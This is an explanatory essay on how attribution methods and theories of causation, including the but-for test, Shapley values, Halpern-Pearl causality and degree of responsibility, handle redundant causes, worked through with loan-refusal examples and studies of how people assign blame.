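# Overdetermination, preemption and how attribution methods divide credit among redundant features

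## A loan refused for more than one sufficient reason

A decision model is any rule, written by hand or fitted to past data by a computer, that turns facts about a case into an output such as "approve" or "refuse". Each fact is a feature, and feature attribution divides the credit for one output among the features. This is fairly easy when every feature makes its own separate difference to the output. It is harder when features are redundant, either because two of them would each have produced the output alone or because two of them carry the same information. Philosophers of causation have argued for decades about outcomes with more than one sufficient cause, often using examples about rocks and windows, and those examples apply to software with little change.

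A loan applicant has a high debt ratio (repayments take up a large share of income) and a recent default on an earlier loan. The lender refuses anyone with either fault, so it refuses this applicant. Which fault caused the refusal?

Both law and philosophy usually start with the but-for test, under which X caused the outcome only if the outcome would not have happened without X. The National Law Review's *‘But-For’ Causation Under Bostock* quotes Justice Gorsuch's version from Bostock, a US Supreme Court case on employment discrimination: "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". Without the debt, the lender would still refuse the loan because of the default, and without the default, it would still refuse because of the debt. By the but-for test, neither fault caused the refusal, although an applicant with neither would have got the loan.

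Neural networks have the same problem. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a small network where either of two inputs is enough to push the output to its maximum. When both inputs are on, switching one off doesn't change the output, so anyone who removes inputs one at a time will conclude that neither matters.

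### Scores, baselines and background populations

An attribution score represents how much one feature contributed to one output. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, define an attribution method as a function that takes a model and one person's features and returns a score for each feature. As *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains, the Shapley value comes from game theory and treats the features as players sharing a payoff. It averages a feature's added effect over all the orders in which the features could be added. Gradient methods use the model's slope, which is how fast the output changes when one feature changes slightly.

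An attribution method measures a contribution relative to a reference input, called the baseline. Shrikumar and colleagues, who chose a blank image as the baseline for images of handwritten digits, advise users to ask what they want to measure differences against. For the loan, a natural baseline is an applicant with neither fault. If a refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0, the amount to divide between debt and default is 1 − 0 = 1.

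Some methods instead use the average output of a background population as the reference. Suppose the population is 100 past applicants, 25 with each combination of debt and default. A lender who refuses for either fault refuses 75 of them, so if a refusal counts as 1, the average output is 0.75. That leaves only 0.25 of credit to divide for the same refusal, instead of 1. SHAP, a family of tools that apply the Shapley value to model outputs, commonly uses such a population to fill in features it treats as missing. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) illustrates this with a salary model. The marginal version of SHAP keeps a worker's education as it is and draws age and seniority from the population, even though education affects seniority.

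The choice of reference group can change which reason ranks first. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives an example from a simulated credit model. One refused applicant's revolving credit (roughly, card borrowing) contributed −0.07 when compared with passing applicants who used 53% of their available credit on average, and 1.14, the largest contribution of any factor, when compared with passing applicants who used 27%. That applicant was the most extreme case of its type in the simulation, so the change would be smaller for most people. US lenders have a similar choice. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates consumer lending, lets them pick reasons in its *Comment for 1002.9* by comparing an applicant, factor by factor, either with people at or just above the pass mark or with all applicants.

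### Four test cases

In Case 1, either fault is enough for a refusal. The lender starts every applicant at 100 points, deducts 40 for high debt and 40 for a recent default, and approves anyone with at least 70.

| High debt | Recent default | Points | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 100 | approve |
| yes | no | 60 | refuse |
| no | yes | 60 | refuse |
| yes | yes | 20 | refuse |

The applicant is in the bottom row. Each fault is individually sufficient, meaning enough to produce the refusal without the other, and the lender counts both in the same way. This is overdetermination, in which two or more individually sufficient causes play the same role in producing an outcome. In *Overdetermining Causes*, Schaffer (2003) gives the example of two vandals whose rocks hit a window at the same instant. Either rock alone would have broken the glass, and neither knocks the other off course.

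**Case 2: it takes both faults.** Keep the same scorecard and lower the pass mark to 50.

| High debt | Recent default | Points | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 100 | approve |
| yes | no | 60 | approve |
| no | yes | 60 | approve |
| yes | yes | 20 | refuse |

Now the but-for test works. The lender would approve the loan if either fault were removed, so each fault is a cause. The two lenders differ only in their pass marks. Each fault takes 40 points off the score in both cases, so attributing the score instead of the decision would give the same answer for both, and the redundancy appears only when the pass mark is applied to the score.

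Whether the but-for test fails also depends on which decision needs explaining. The second lender approves an applicant with a clean record for two sufficient reasons, the low debt and the absence of a default, so the test fails for that approval as it did for the refusal in case 1.

In **Case 3**, a staged lender checks debt first and refuses immediately if it is high. It opens the applicant's default record only if they pass that check.

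| High debt | Recent default | Lender opens the default record | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | yes | approve |
| yes | no | no | refuse |
| no | yes | yes | refuse |
| yes | yes | no | refuse |

An applicant with both faults is refused at the first check, so the second check never happens, even though the default would have been enough for a refusal. This is called preemption, where two causes are present and each is sufficient on its own, but only one produces the outcome. In the textbook example, which *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) retells, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first.

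Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, have a nastier bank with the same structure. The Old Boys' Club Bank looks at credit scores only for men and rejects everyone else outright. Alice, who has bad credit, gets rejected. Had she been a man, the bank would have checked her score and rejected her for that; had her credit been good, the bank would still have turned her away without looking. So the but-for test acquits both her gender and her credit, when plainly it was her gender. (The held-fixed test, a but-for test run while chosen intermediate facts stay as they actually were, gets this right.)

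The decision columns of cases 1 and 3 are identical in every row. The cases differ only in how the lender reaches the decision, and in practice that difference can be very small. In many programming languages, a line of code that refuses a loan "if high debt or recent default" skips the second condition once the first is true, so a programmer who meant to write case 1 may have written case 3.

**In case 4, two columns carry one piece of information.** The lender's file holds each applicant's debt ratio and a debt grade, which a credit bureau computes from that ratio alone. The model uses the ratio but not the grade. Half of all applicants have high debt.

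| High debt ratio | Poor debt grade | Applicants per 100 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 50 | approve |
| yes | no | 0 | refuse |
| no | yes | 0 | approve |
| yes | yes | 50 | refuse |

The but-for test identifies the ratio as the cause, because changing it alone reverses the decision, while changing the grade alone has no effect. But both changes produce an applicant who doesn't exist, since nobody has a high ratio with a good grade or a low ratio with a bad one. Among real applicants, the grade predicts refusal perfectly.

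### Redundancy in the rule and redundancy in the data

People use the word "redundant" for both case 1 and case 4, which causes much confusion. Two features are functionally redundant in a model when its rule makes either one enough for the output. They are statistically redundant in a population when they are correlated, so that one predicts the other.

A model can have functional redundancy without statistical redundancy. In case 1, with the even population from earlier (25 applicants in each row), 25 of the 50 applicants with high debt have a default, and so do 25 of the 50 without high debt. Knowing an applicant's debt therefore doesn't help you predict whether they have a default, but either high debt or a default is still enough for a refusal. Case 4 is the reverse, because the ratio and the grade predict each other perfectly but the grade has no effect on the decision.

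Both can hold at once, and with real borrowers they probably often do, since people with heavy debts are more likely to miss payments. Schaffer illustrates the combination with a broken window. Two separate rocks striking it together would be a coincidence. When one big rock breaks it, the rock's eastern and western halves are each heavy enough to break the glass, and they arrive together because they are joined. He calls such causes lawfully yoked. Case 1 resembles the two vandals if the faults are independent, and is closer to the big rock if they are correlated.

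### What the applicant can do with the answer

In case 1 the applicant must repair both faults to reverse the decision, while in case 2 either repair is enough. An applicant who pays down debt while the default stays on file would still be refused by the first lender but would get a loan from the second. A genuine default can be repaired only by waiting for it to drop out of the period the lender checks, so the applicant in case 1 must wait even after paying down the debt.

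A US lender that refuses credit has to state its principal reasons, but the notice may well be the same in both cases. The first method the CFPB allows compares the applicant with people at or just above the pass mark. In case 1 only people with clean records pass, so the applicant falls 40 points short on debt and 40 on default. In case 2 the people just above the mark have one fault each, so if the two faults are equally common among them, the applicant falls 20 points short on each. The two factors tie in both cases, and the notice lists "debt ratio" and "recent default". The lender doesn't have to describe how either factor counted against the applicant, so the applicant can't tell from the notice whether to fix one or both.

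Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show how a notice can leave out the useful correction. They examine a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo that ranks reasons by Shapley value. Suppose a short credit history and high card utilisation together add 4 to the applicant's log-odds of default (the logarithm of the odds, a common scale for credit models) and neither adds anything alone, as in case 2. A late payment adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value gives 2 each to the short history and the high utilisation, so a notice with room for two reasons names the late payment and the inquiries. Yet correcting the utilisation figure alone would remove the full 4. If that figure was a clerical error, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

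If lenders rank each factor by what changing it alone would achieve, neither factor in case 1 gets any credit. The penalty there applies if either of two factors is bad, so replacing only one leaves it in place. Shanklin and colleagues raise this objection to their own suggestion and don't offer a rule that handles both cases.

Cheon and colleagues trained three types of model on each of three public lending datasets and checked what every refused applicant could change. The share who could get approved only by changing two or more features at once ran from 21.6% to 37.0% on home-equity data from the scoring company FICO, from 18.3% to 23.4% on a German dataset, and from 6.6% to 12.5% on the GiveMeCredit dataset. These figures differ from counts of case 1 because they include people with several small faults, none of which would have led to refusal alone, and exclude anyone with a sufficient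 fault that can't be changed, whom Cheon and colleagues class as having no way to get approved. They still suggest that advice to fix one thing is wrong for a sizeable minority of refused applicants.

European law also leans towards but-for reasoning. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes a ruling about an Austrian customer refused a €10-a-month phone contract. It suggests that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result. In case 1, a lender that tried one variation at a time would find no different result to report. The court's wording doesn't rule out varying two things together, which would reveal the joint repair.

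It still wouldn't separate case 1 from case 3, because the same changes flip the same decisions in both. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) argues more generally that counterfactual explanations, which report what change would have altered an output, miss both overdetermination and preemption. The distinction matters legally for a US lender. According to the CFPB, the reasons in a notice must describe factors the lender "actually considered or scored", and if the lender combines a scoring stage with a human review, they must come from the stage the applicant failed. The agency withdrew a 2022 circular on complex algorithms in 2025, but Shanklin and colleagues note that the duty to give reasons is still in force after a 2026 rule change. So the staged lender should name the debt and leave out the default, which nobody looked at.

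That notice would be true, but an applicant who acted on it would pay down the debt, apply again and be turned down at the second check for the default. In case 3, the cause of the refusal differs from the list of things to repair, and a single score per feature has to represent both.

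## How theories of causation handle redundant causes

Under the but-for test, the refusals in cases 1 and 3 have no cause. The more careful theory that the philosopher David Lewis published in 1973 has the same problem. In Lewis's terms, an outcome depends on an event if the event passes the but-for test. An event causes an outcome if the outcome depends on it directly, or if a chain of events connects the two and each depends on the one before.

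In 1986 Lewis grouped preemption and overdetermination together under the name redundant causation. Lewis's chain deals with some preemption cases and fails on others.

### Early preemption, late preemption and trumping

Suppose Suzy throws a rock at a bottle while Billy stands by, ready to throw if she doesn't. She throws, Billy drops his rock, and the bottle shatters. The shattering doesn't depend on her throw, since Billy would have thrown instead. But if Suzy's rock had vanished halfway there, after Billy had dropped his, the bottle would have survived. So the shattering depends on the rock's flight, the flight depends on the throw, and this chain of dependence makes the throw a cause.

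This is early preemption, where the backup is stopped before the outcome happens. The argument requires us to suppose that the rock vanishes in mid-air and to leave the past unchanged. If we instead reasoned backwards that, with no rock in flight, Suzy can't have thrown and so Billy did, the bottle would still break and the chain would fail.

In late preemption, Suzy and Billy both throw, and Suzy's rock arrives slightly sooner. Billy's rock remains a backup until the bottle shatters, so even if Suzy's had vanished an inch from the glass, his would have broken the bottle. This means no complete chain of dependence connects Suzy's throw to the shattering, and on the 1973 theory neither throw caused it.

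One repair is to count a shattering a tenth of a second later as a different event, so that this exact shattering depends on Suzy's throw. Schaffer, following Lewis, rejects this because it makes almost everything a cause. For example, a hound baying in the distance during a murder would count as a cause of the murder, because the sound slightly changes exactly how the murder happens.

In 1986, Lewis proposed his own repair, quasi-dependence. It compares the process that leads from Suzy's throw to the shattering with exact copies of that process in other surroundings. In most of these, Billy is absent and the shattering depends on the throw, so Lewis counts the original process as causal too. Billy's throw doesn't qualify, because no process runs all the way from it to the shattering. In 2003, Schaffer reported an emerging consensus around a similar idea, that the process starting with a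 preempting cause runs to completion while the backup's process stops short.

In 2000, Schaffer described a harder case, which he called trumping. A major and a sergeant shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and the soldiers, who always obey the senior officer, advance. If the major had kept quiet, they would have obeyed the sergeant. Nothing interrupts the sergeant's order, and the soldiers hear both orders, yet they seem to be obeying the major.

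Dependence fails here because the soldiers would have advanced if either order had been missing. Quasi-dependence wrongly counts both orders as causes, because most copies of the sergeant's process have no major in them, and in those the advance does depend on the sergeant's order. Lewis responded in 2000 with an account based on influence. Roughly, one event causes another if changes in whether, when and how the first happens would change whether, when and how the second does. The soldiers would have retreated if the major had shouted "Retreat!", but they would still have advanced if only the sergeant had.

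Philosophers disagree about whether trumping is a separate kind. Sarmiento, Bourgne and Ganascia (2025), in *Formalising Overdetermination in a Labelled Transition System*, try to settle such questions with formal definitions. They represent a scenario as a series of states and events. Two events are redundant if the outcome happens with both present and with either one removed, but not with both removed. (They call all such cases overdetermination, a wider use of the word than the one here.) They then trace each event's path to the outcome when both events are present. The case is early preemption if something on the first path interrupts the second, and late preemption if the outcome itself interrupts it. It is trumping if both paths run to the end through the same intermediate fact and one gets there sooner. Their other three categories are varieties of overdetermination.

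The definitions are clear, but applying them requires choosing how to describe the cause. Sarmiento and colleagues discuss a boat that stops because a bridge has collapsed across the river, with a second collapsed bridge further along. If the boat stops because there is an obstacle in front of it, this is late preemption, because the boat never approaches the second bridge. If it stops because the river is blocked in general, and the first bridge fell first, this is trumping. If each bridge blocks the river in its own way, this is overdetermination. The staged lender in case 3 can also be classified in more than one way. It is early preemption if failing the debt check prevents the second check, and late preemption if the refusal itself closes the file.

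### Is each overdeterminer a cause, or only the pair?

None of these repairs was designed for the case of two vandals whose rocks hit the window together. Schaffer distinguishes individualism, the view that each throw caused the window to break, from collectivism, the view that only the two throws together did. Simple dependence leads to collectivism, because the window would have stayed intact only if neither vandal had thrown. Schaffer says that Lewis, J. L. Mackie and Daniel Hausman all found the case intuitively unclear and chose collectivism because their theories supported it.

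Schaffer, an individualist, argues that each redundant cause is a cause in its own right because it plays the roles that causes play. Suppose two vandals throw rocks that break a window together. Knowing that one vandal threw accurately is enough to predict that the window will break. That throw also explains the breakage to someone who has never heard of the other rock. A faster throw would have broken the glass sooner, and a judge would not excuse either vandal on the grounds that the window was going to break anyway.

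Schaffer requires an event to do all of these jobs. The first alone isn't enough, because Billy's rock can do it despite arriving too late to break the bottle. Anyone who knows that he threw can predict a broken bottle. The third job may not carry over from breaking glass to other cases. A harder throw changes when and how the glass breaks, but a loan decision is yes or no, so a slightly worse debt ratio doesn't change the refusal in case 1.

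The British philosopher D. H. Mellor denied that overdeterminers (the individual causes in such a case) can be used to predict or explain the outcome. He thought a cause must raise the outcome's probability to do this, and with the other rock on its way, that probability is already 1. Schaffer answers with a case of preemption, in which a feeble but determined vandal throws first and this stops a strong but timid one from throwing. The feeble throw lowers the chance that the window breaks but still breaks it, so a cause doesn't have to raise the probability of its effect.

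The philosopher Louis Loeb argues that different purposes call for different views of causation. If you recall an acquaintance's name just as a friend whispers it to you, Loeb counts this as remembering, so your old knowledge must have caused your present knowledge, as individualism says. But when two assassins shoot a victim at once, Loeb finds it unclear that either of them killed him, and concludes that killing needs a collectivist notion of cause. Schaffer replies that an unclear verdict fits both views equally well.

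Schaffer's second argument is probably his best. A complete process runs from each vandal's hand to the glass, and such a process distinguishes Suzy's throw from Billy's. A collectivist who denies that any individual vandal is a cause, because the window would have broken anyway, needs to explain why the same reasoning doesn't apply to Suzy's throw. Schaffer admits that the argument is programmatic, since nobody has a finished theory of preemption.

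He also asks where the pair of throws gets its causal power. If neither throw causes anything, it's puzzling that the two together break the window. If each throw causes part of the breakage, that part is already enough to break the window alone, so it's odd to deny that the throw caused the breakage. This argument works well for forces, but it's less clear that it applies to a written rule, where "either fault is enough" doesn't describe two forces adding up.

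The last argument concerns wording. Schaffer suggests that people tend to think of nine causes when they hear about nine riflemen, but of one cause when they hear about one firing squad. He attributes the second reaction to our habit of picking out the cause under discussion and ignoring the rest. He finds no similar explanation that a collectivist could give for the first reaction.

Martin Bunzl argued in 1979 that overdetermination never happens, because each rock affects exactly how the glass breaks and is therefore necessary for that exact breakage. This argument relies on the strict view of events, so it faces the same objection that anything that slightly changes how an event happens, like the baying hound, counts as one of its causes.

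Ned Hall's essay *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004) suggests why the dispute lasts. Hall distinguishes dependence from production, which means actually bringing something about, and either can occur without the other. Suppose Suzy is a pilot on her way to bomb a target, and Billy, her escort, shoots down an enemy fighter that would have stopped her. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, but the shot doesn't produce it. In the example of the two rocks, Suzy's throw produces the shattering, but the shattering doesn't depend on her throw. In the vandals example, each throw produces the breakage, which depends only on the two throws together.

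If Hall is right, the individualist is mostly describing production and the collectivist is mostly describing dependence, so both could be correct. Anyone who wants a single score per cause still has to decide whether it should measure production or dependence.

### Structural models and the held-fixed test

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl built a formal test for these cases, first published in 2001. It runs on a structural model, which is a list of variables together with an equation for each one that sets its value from the others. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, introduces the idea with a forest fire that may start from lightning or from an arsonist's match. Each variable is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If either is enough to start a fire, the equation is

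fire = max(lightning, match)

and if the wood is so wet that it takes both,

fire = min(lightning, match).

Replacing lightning and match with debt and default gives the rules of cases 1 and 2. The equals sign works like an assignment in a computer program, so the right-hand side sets the left, never the reverse. If a volcano starts the fire, you can't conclude anything about the match. To find what would have happened without the match, you replace its equation with "match = 0", leave the other equations unchanged, and recalculate.

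For the rocks, the obvious model says that the bottle shatters if Suzy throws or Billy throws. That is the first fire equation again, and it can't tell Suzy from Billy. Halpern and Pearl add two variables for what happens in between:

- Suzy's rock hits if Suzy throws.
- Billy's rock hits if Billy throws and Suzy's rock doesn't hit.
- The bottle shatters if either rock hits.

| | Suzy throws | Billy throws | Suzy's rock hits | Billy's rock hits | Bottle shatters |
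|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy doesn't throw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suzy doesn't throw, Billy's hit held at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Billy doesn't throw | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The second row is the ordinary but-for test, which fails because Billy's rock breaks the bottle if Suzy doesn't throw. The third row holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. The bottle then survives without Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw fails this test because Suzy's rock still hits the bottle without it, whichever other facts are held at their actual values. The test also requires that the candidate cause and the outcome both really happened, and that the cause contain nothing superfluous, so dropping a cigarette can cause a fire but dropping a cigarette and sneezing can't.

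The situation in the third row is strange, though, because Billy throws with perfect aim at a standing bottle and his rock doesn't hit it. The same method gives a bad answer in another case. An engineer flips a railway switch so that a train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train arrives as it would have anyway. If we hold fixed that the train didn't travel on the left track, and suppose that the engineer didn't flip the switch, the train is on neither track and never arrives. By this method, then, flipping the switch caused the arrival.

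*Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern 2008) had already concluded that causation depends on more than the equations, and proposed adding information about what is normal. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern 2015) applies this to the train. A train that stays off the left track when the switch points left is less normal than what really happened, so the scenario doesn't count. But a perfectly aimed rock that fails to hit an intact bottle looks abnormal in much the same way, so it isn't obvious how to exclude the engineer's scenario and keep Suzy's.

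### Three versions of the test

All three published versions of the test make Suzy's throw a cause and Billy's not. They disagree about overdetermination.

The 2001 version lets you give other variables values they never had. To show that Suzy's throw is a cause, you can suppose that Billy didn't throw. On its own, this would also let you suppose that Suzy didn't throw and make Billy's throw a cause, so Halpern and Pearl added a second requirement. With the candidate cause back in place, the outcome must still happen under your supposition, even if you return variables on the path from the candidate to the outcome to their actual values. Billy's throw fails this requirement because, if he throws and Suzy doesn't, the bottle survives once you return "Billy's rock hits" to its actual value of 0.

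The 2005 version tightens this requirement because of a case from Hopkins and Pearl. One man loads a second man's gun, the second man never fires, and a third man shoots a prisoner dead with his own gun. Under the 2001 version, we may suppose that the second man fired and the third didn't. The death then depends on the loading, so the loading counts as a cause even though nobody fired that gun. The 2005 version also requires the outcome to occur when only some of these suppositions are kept. If we keep only the supposition that the third man didn't shoot, the second man doesn't fire either and the prisoner lives, so the loading isn't a cause.

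In 2015 Halpern removed the suppositions. You can still hold other variables at the values they actually had, as in the table, but you can't change them. This makes the second requirement unnecessary and gives the right answer about the loaded gun. It also avoids a problem in the earlier versions. If candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2, B's voters aren't causes of A's victory, but under the earlier versions they become causes if a third candidate who gets no votes is added to the ballot.

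When either lightning or a match is enough to start the forest fire and both occur, the 2001 and 2005 versions let you suppose that nobody dropped the match. The fire then depends on the lightning, so the lightning is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the match. The 2015 version doesn't allow that supposition. Removing the lightning or the match alone doesn't prevent the fire, but removing both does, so the cause is the pair, and each is only part of a cause. When the fire needs both, each is a cause in its own right under all versions.

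Formally, the earlier versions are individualist and the 2015 version is collectivist. Halpern considers the new version better at distinguishing "either is enough" from "both are needed", but accepts that someone could prefer the old verdict. The difference is small in practice. Halpern proves that any part of a cause under the 2015 version is a full cause under both earlier ones, and suggests that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts in this sense.

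Which events count as causes also depends on the model's level of detail. Suppose you add three variables to the forest model, recording whether the fire started from lightning alone, from the match alone or from both. If you hold the first two at 0, their actual values, and remove the lightning, there is no fire. Lightning is therefore a full cause after all, and so is the match. Suppose instead that you add only the variable for "match alone", and say that the fire starts from lightning or from the match alone. Now lightning is the only cause and the match isn't even part of one, so adding one variable has turned overdetermination into preemption. The forest burns in the same circumstances in all three models. Halpern sees this dependence on the choice of variables as a strength, because the choice shows which differences the modeller cares about.

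Intermediate variables can cause trouble for related theories as well. The H-account, a version of the test that Hall discussed in 2007, requires everything on the path from cause to outcome to keep its actual value while you change things elsewhere. Halpern applies it to an example in which two people vote for a measure that needs only one vote, and a machine adds up the votes. To show that the first vote matters, you have to take away the second, but that changes the machine's total from 2 to 1. The H-account doesn't allow this change, so under it neither vote is a cause. A credit scorecard also adds up points. In case 1, removing one fault would raise the applicant's points from 20 to 60, so under the H-account neither fault would have caused the refusal.

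### Evidence that something blocked the backup

Halpern describes two companies that dump waste in a river, 100 kilograms from the first and 60 from the second, and asks which of them killed the fish. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, both companies did by the but-for test, because removing either company's waste would have saved them. If it takes 50, the deaths are overdetermined, because either company's waste is enough alone. The case is more awkward if it takes 80, because the first company's waste is enough alone and the second's isn't.

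Under the 2015 version, only the first company is a cause. Under the earlier versions, whether the second company is also a cause depends on how much the first could have dumped. If the first could only have dumped 100 kilograms or nothing, the second is not a cause. If the first could have dumped 50, the second is a cause, because 50 kilograms would not be enough without the second company's 60. Halpern notes that the law usually treats the second company as a contributor, and doubts that this should depend on how much the first could have dumped.

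Dyrkolbotn (2017) makes the same point with a poisoning example in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*. Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose, Julie gives him a whole one, and Bob dies. Under the 2015 version, Jane's dose isn't part of the cause. But if Julie could not have given less than half a lethal dose, both women would have to give less to save Bob, and Jane's dose becomes part of the cause. It also becomes part of the cause if Mary and Mia replace Julie and each give him 99% of a lethal dose, although Jane's share of the poison is then smaller.

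Dyrkolbotn reasons that if Jane's dose wasn't a cause, something must have preempted it, and nothing in the story did. Under his principle of presumption, or "preemption requires proof", an event counts as a cause if it would pass the but-for test once you changed some of the known causes, unless there is independent evidence that something blocked it. There is such evidence for Billy, whose rock never hit the bottle, but not for Jane. The evidence must come from a fact that isn't itself a cause of the outcome. Otherwise, two overdeterminers could each serve as proof that the other wasn't a cause.

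The 2005 version gives the right answer in Jane's case, but Dyrkolbotn shows that it violates the principle in a more complicated case, where two doses of antidote act as a poison. So neither of the two main versions satisfies the principle in all cases.

The principle is attractive because it makes preemption a fact that someone can check. For the staged lender, a log showing that nobody opened the default record would prove that the default was preempted. The drawback is that if the lender kept no record of its steps, under the principle we would have to count the default as a cause, even though it did nothing.

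### Degree of responsibility

All of these tests give only yes-or-no results, and Urbaniak and colleagues point out that this leaves out differences of degree. In their example, one person drops a lit match beside a petrol pump. Another drops one two hundred feet away, where it sets fire to the tail of a passing squirrel, which runs to the petrol station in a panic. Both people caused a fire, and the held-fixed test treats them alike.

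Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* was the first paper to quantify the test. Let k be the smallest number of other things you would have to change to make the outcome depend on the candidate cause. The candidate's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), or 0 if it isn't a cause. This measures redundancy and wouldn't help with the squirrel example.

If two causes are each sufficient, one has to be removed before the outcome depends on the other, so k is 1 and each scores 1/2. If both causes are necessary, the outcome already depends on each of them, so k is 0 and each scores 1. In a majority vote of 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch sides, making the vote 6–5, before any one voter on the winning side could change the result. So k is 5, and each voter scores 1/6.

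| Case | k | Score of each cause | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two causes, either enough | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Two causes, both needed | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Vote of 11 to 0 | 5 | 1/6 | 11/6 |
| Vote of 6 to 5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

The scores in the first row add up to 1 because any one of the causes is enough to produce the outcome. With three such causes, each would score 1/3. Under other rules, the total can vary widely. In a vote of 1001 to 0, each voter scores 1/501, for a total just under 2.

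The responsibility score measures how close the outcome came to depending on one particular cause. Several causes can be close at once, so the scores aren't shares of a total. Chockler and Halpern suggest using the score to check how well a system tolerates faults. If three components could each do a job alone, each scores 1/3, and the system can lose any two of them. If a component scores 1, the system can't work without it. The 2016 paper *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* adds that the score roughly matches how people allocate responsibility.

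The score has a practical meaning for a refused applicant, at least in cases 1 and 2, because k is the number of other faults to repair before repairing this one makes a difference. Since k is 1 for the first lender and 0 for the second, the two refusals have different scores even though they would produce the same notice.

Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility works less well for preemption. Billy scores 0, as he should. Suzy scores 1/2 in the simple model, which has no variables for the hits. In the fuller model she scores 1, because holding Billy's miss fixed doesn't count as a change. Chockler and Halpern note that it is odd for a perfect throw to miss, and say that ruling out that scenario returns her score to 1/2. In case 3, the debt would likewise score 1 or 1/2 and the default would score 0, even though the applicant has to repair both.

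Chockler and Halpern define a separate measure, degree of blame, for people who don't know what situation they are in. It is a person's average degree of responsibility over the situations they think possible, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Suppose Suzy, before she throws, thinks four situations equally likely: the bottle is already broken, the two rocks will hit together, hers will hit first, or Billy won't throw. Her responsibility in those situations would be 0, 1/2, 1 and 1, so her degree of blame is 5/8. In a firing squad of ten where only one rifle is loaded and nobody knows which, one marksman has responsibility 1 and the other nine have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

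## How people judge redundant causes

Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), comes from a formal definition, which can be useful even if nobody reasons that way. But a lender has to explain a refusal in terms the applicant understands, so it matters whether people's judgments follow the score. Psychologists have mostly tested this with team games, where overdetermination is easy to arrange. For example, several players fail when any one failure would have been enough for the team to lose.

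### Blame for a team's loss

Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2010) ran the first test of the score in *Spreading the blame*. Their 69 participants each played ten rounds of a counting game in a team with three computer players. In each round, participants had 12 seconds to count the triangles in a complicated diagram. They then saw everyone's answers and rated each player's responsibility for the team's win or loss from 0 to 10.

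Each participant played under one of three rules. Under the first, the team lost if the four players' errors added up to more than 6. Under the second, it lost if any player's count was off by more than 2, so one bad answer was enough to lose, like one fault in case 1. Under the third, it won if at least one player was exactly right, so it lost only if all four were wrong, much as case 2 requires both faults.

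The table shows three ways of predicting the ratings for a loss under the second rule. John and Toby were both over the limit, and either error alone would have been enough to lose the round.

| Player | Error | Degree of responsibility × 10 | But-for test | In proportion to error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Toby | 3 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Mark | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Kathy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

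Gerstenberg and Lagnado correlated each set of predictions with each participant's 40 ratings. The median correlation was 0.61 for degree of responsibility, 0.46 for the but-for test and 0.42 for ratings in proportion to error. Degree of responsibility fitted best for 52 of the 69 participants, proportion to error for the other 17, and the but-for test for none.

A correlation of 0.61 leaves more than half of the variation unexplained, and the size of the errors accounted for part of that. Under the second rule, participants blamed a player who was off by 4 more than one who was off by 3, although both were over the limit and the team lost either way. A lender's rule has the same kind of threshold, so people may well blame a very high debt ratio more than one just over the limit, even if the lender treats them identically.

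### Pivotality and criticality

Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, proposed that people combine pivotality and criticality. Pivotality is how close a player came to making the difference between winning and losing. The paper measures it by degree of responsibility, so a player who passes the but-for test has a pivotality of 1. Criticality is how important the player looked before anyone had played.

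Suppose a team has two players. If both must succeed for the team to win, each is fully critical, with a score of 1. If one success is enough, each scores 1/2. More generally, a player's criticality is

1 − (chance of winning if the player fails) / (chance of winning if the player succeeds).

If both players must succeed for the team to win, the team can't win when one fails, so the fraction is 0 and criticality is 1. If one success is enough and the other player has an even chance of succeeding, the fraction is 0.5 / 1, so criticality is 1/2.

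Participants judged a player's criticality clearly differently depending on whether the team needed both players to succeed or only one. Their ratings correlated at 0.97 with a simple rule that gives 1 to a player the team can't win without and otherwise splits 1 equally among the players who could stand in for each other. The correlation was only 0.62 with an alternative that defines criticality as the chance that a player will turn out to be pivotal. This alternative doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of team. A player is pivotal if their teammate succeeds when both are needed, and if their teammate fails when one is enough, so with even odds the chance is 1/2 either way.

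The experiment had 40 participants, recruited online. They first rated criticality, then judged how responsible one player, A, was for the results of teams in a game show. Each player had to click on a moving dot often enough to succeed. The teams varied in size and in which players had to succeed for the team to win.

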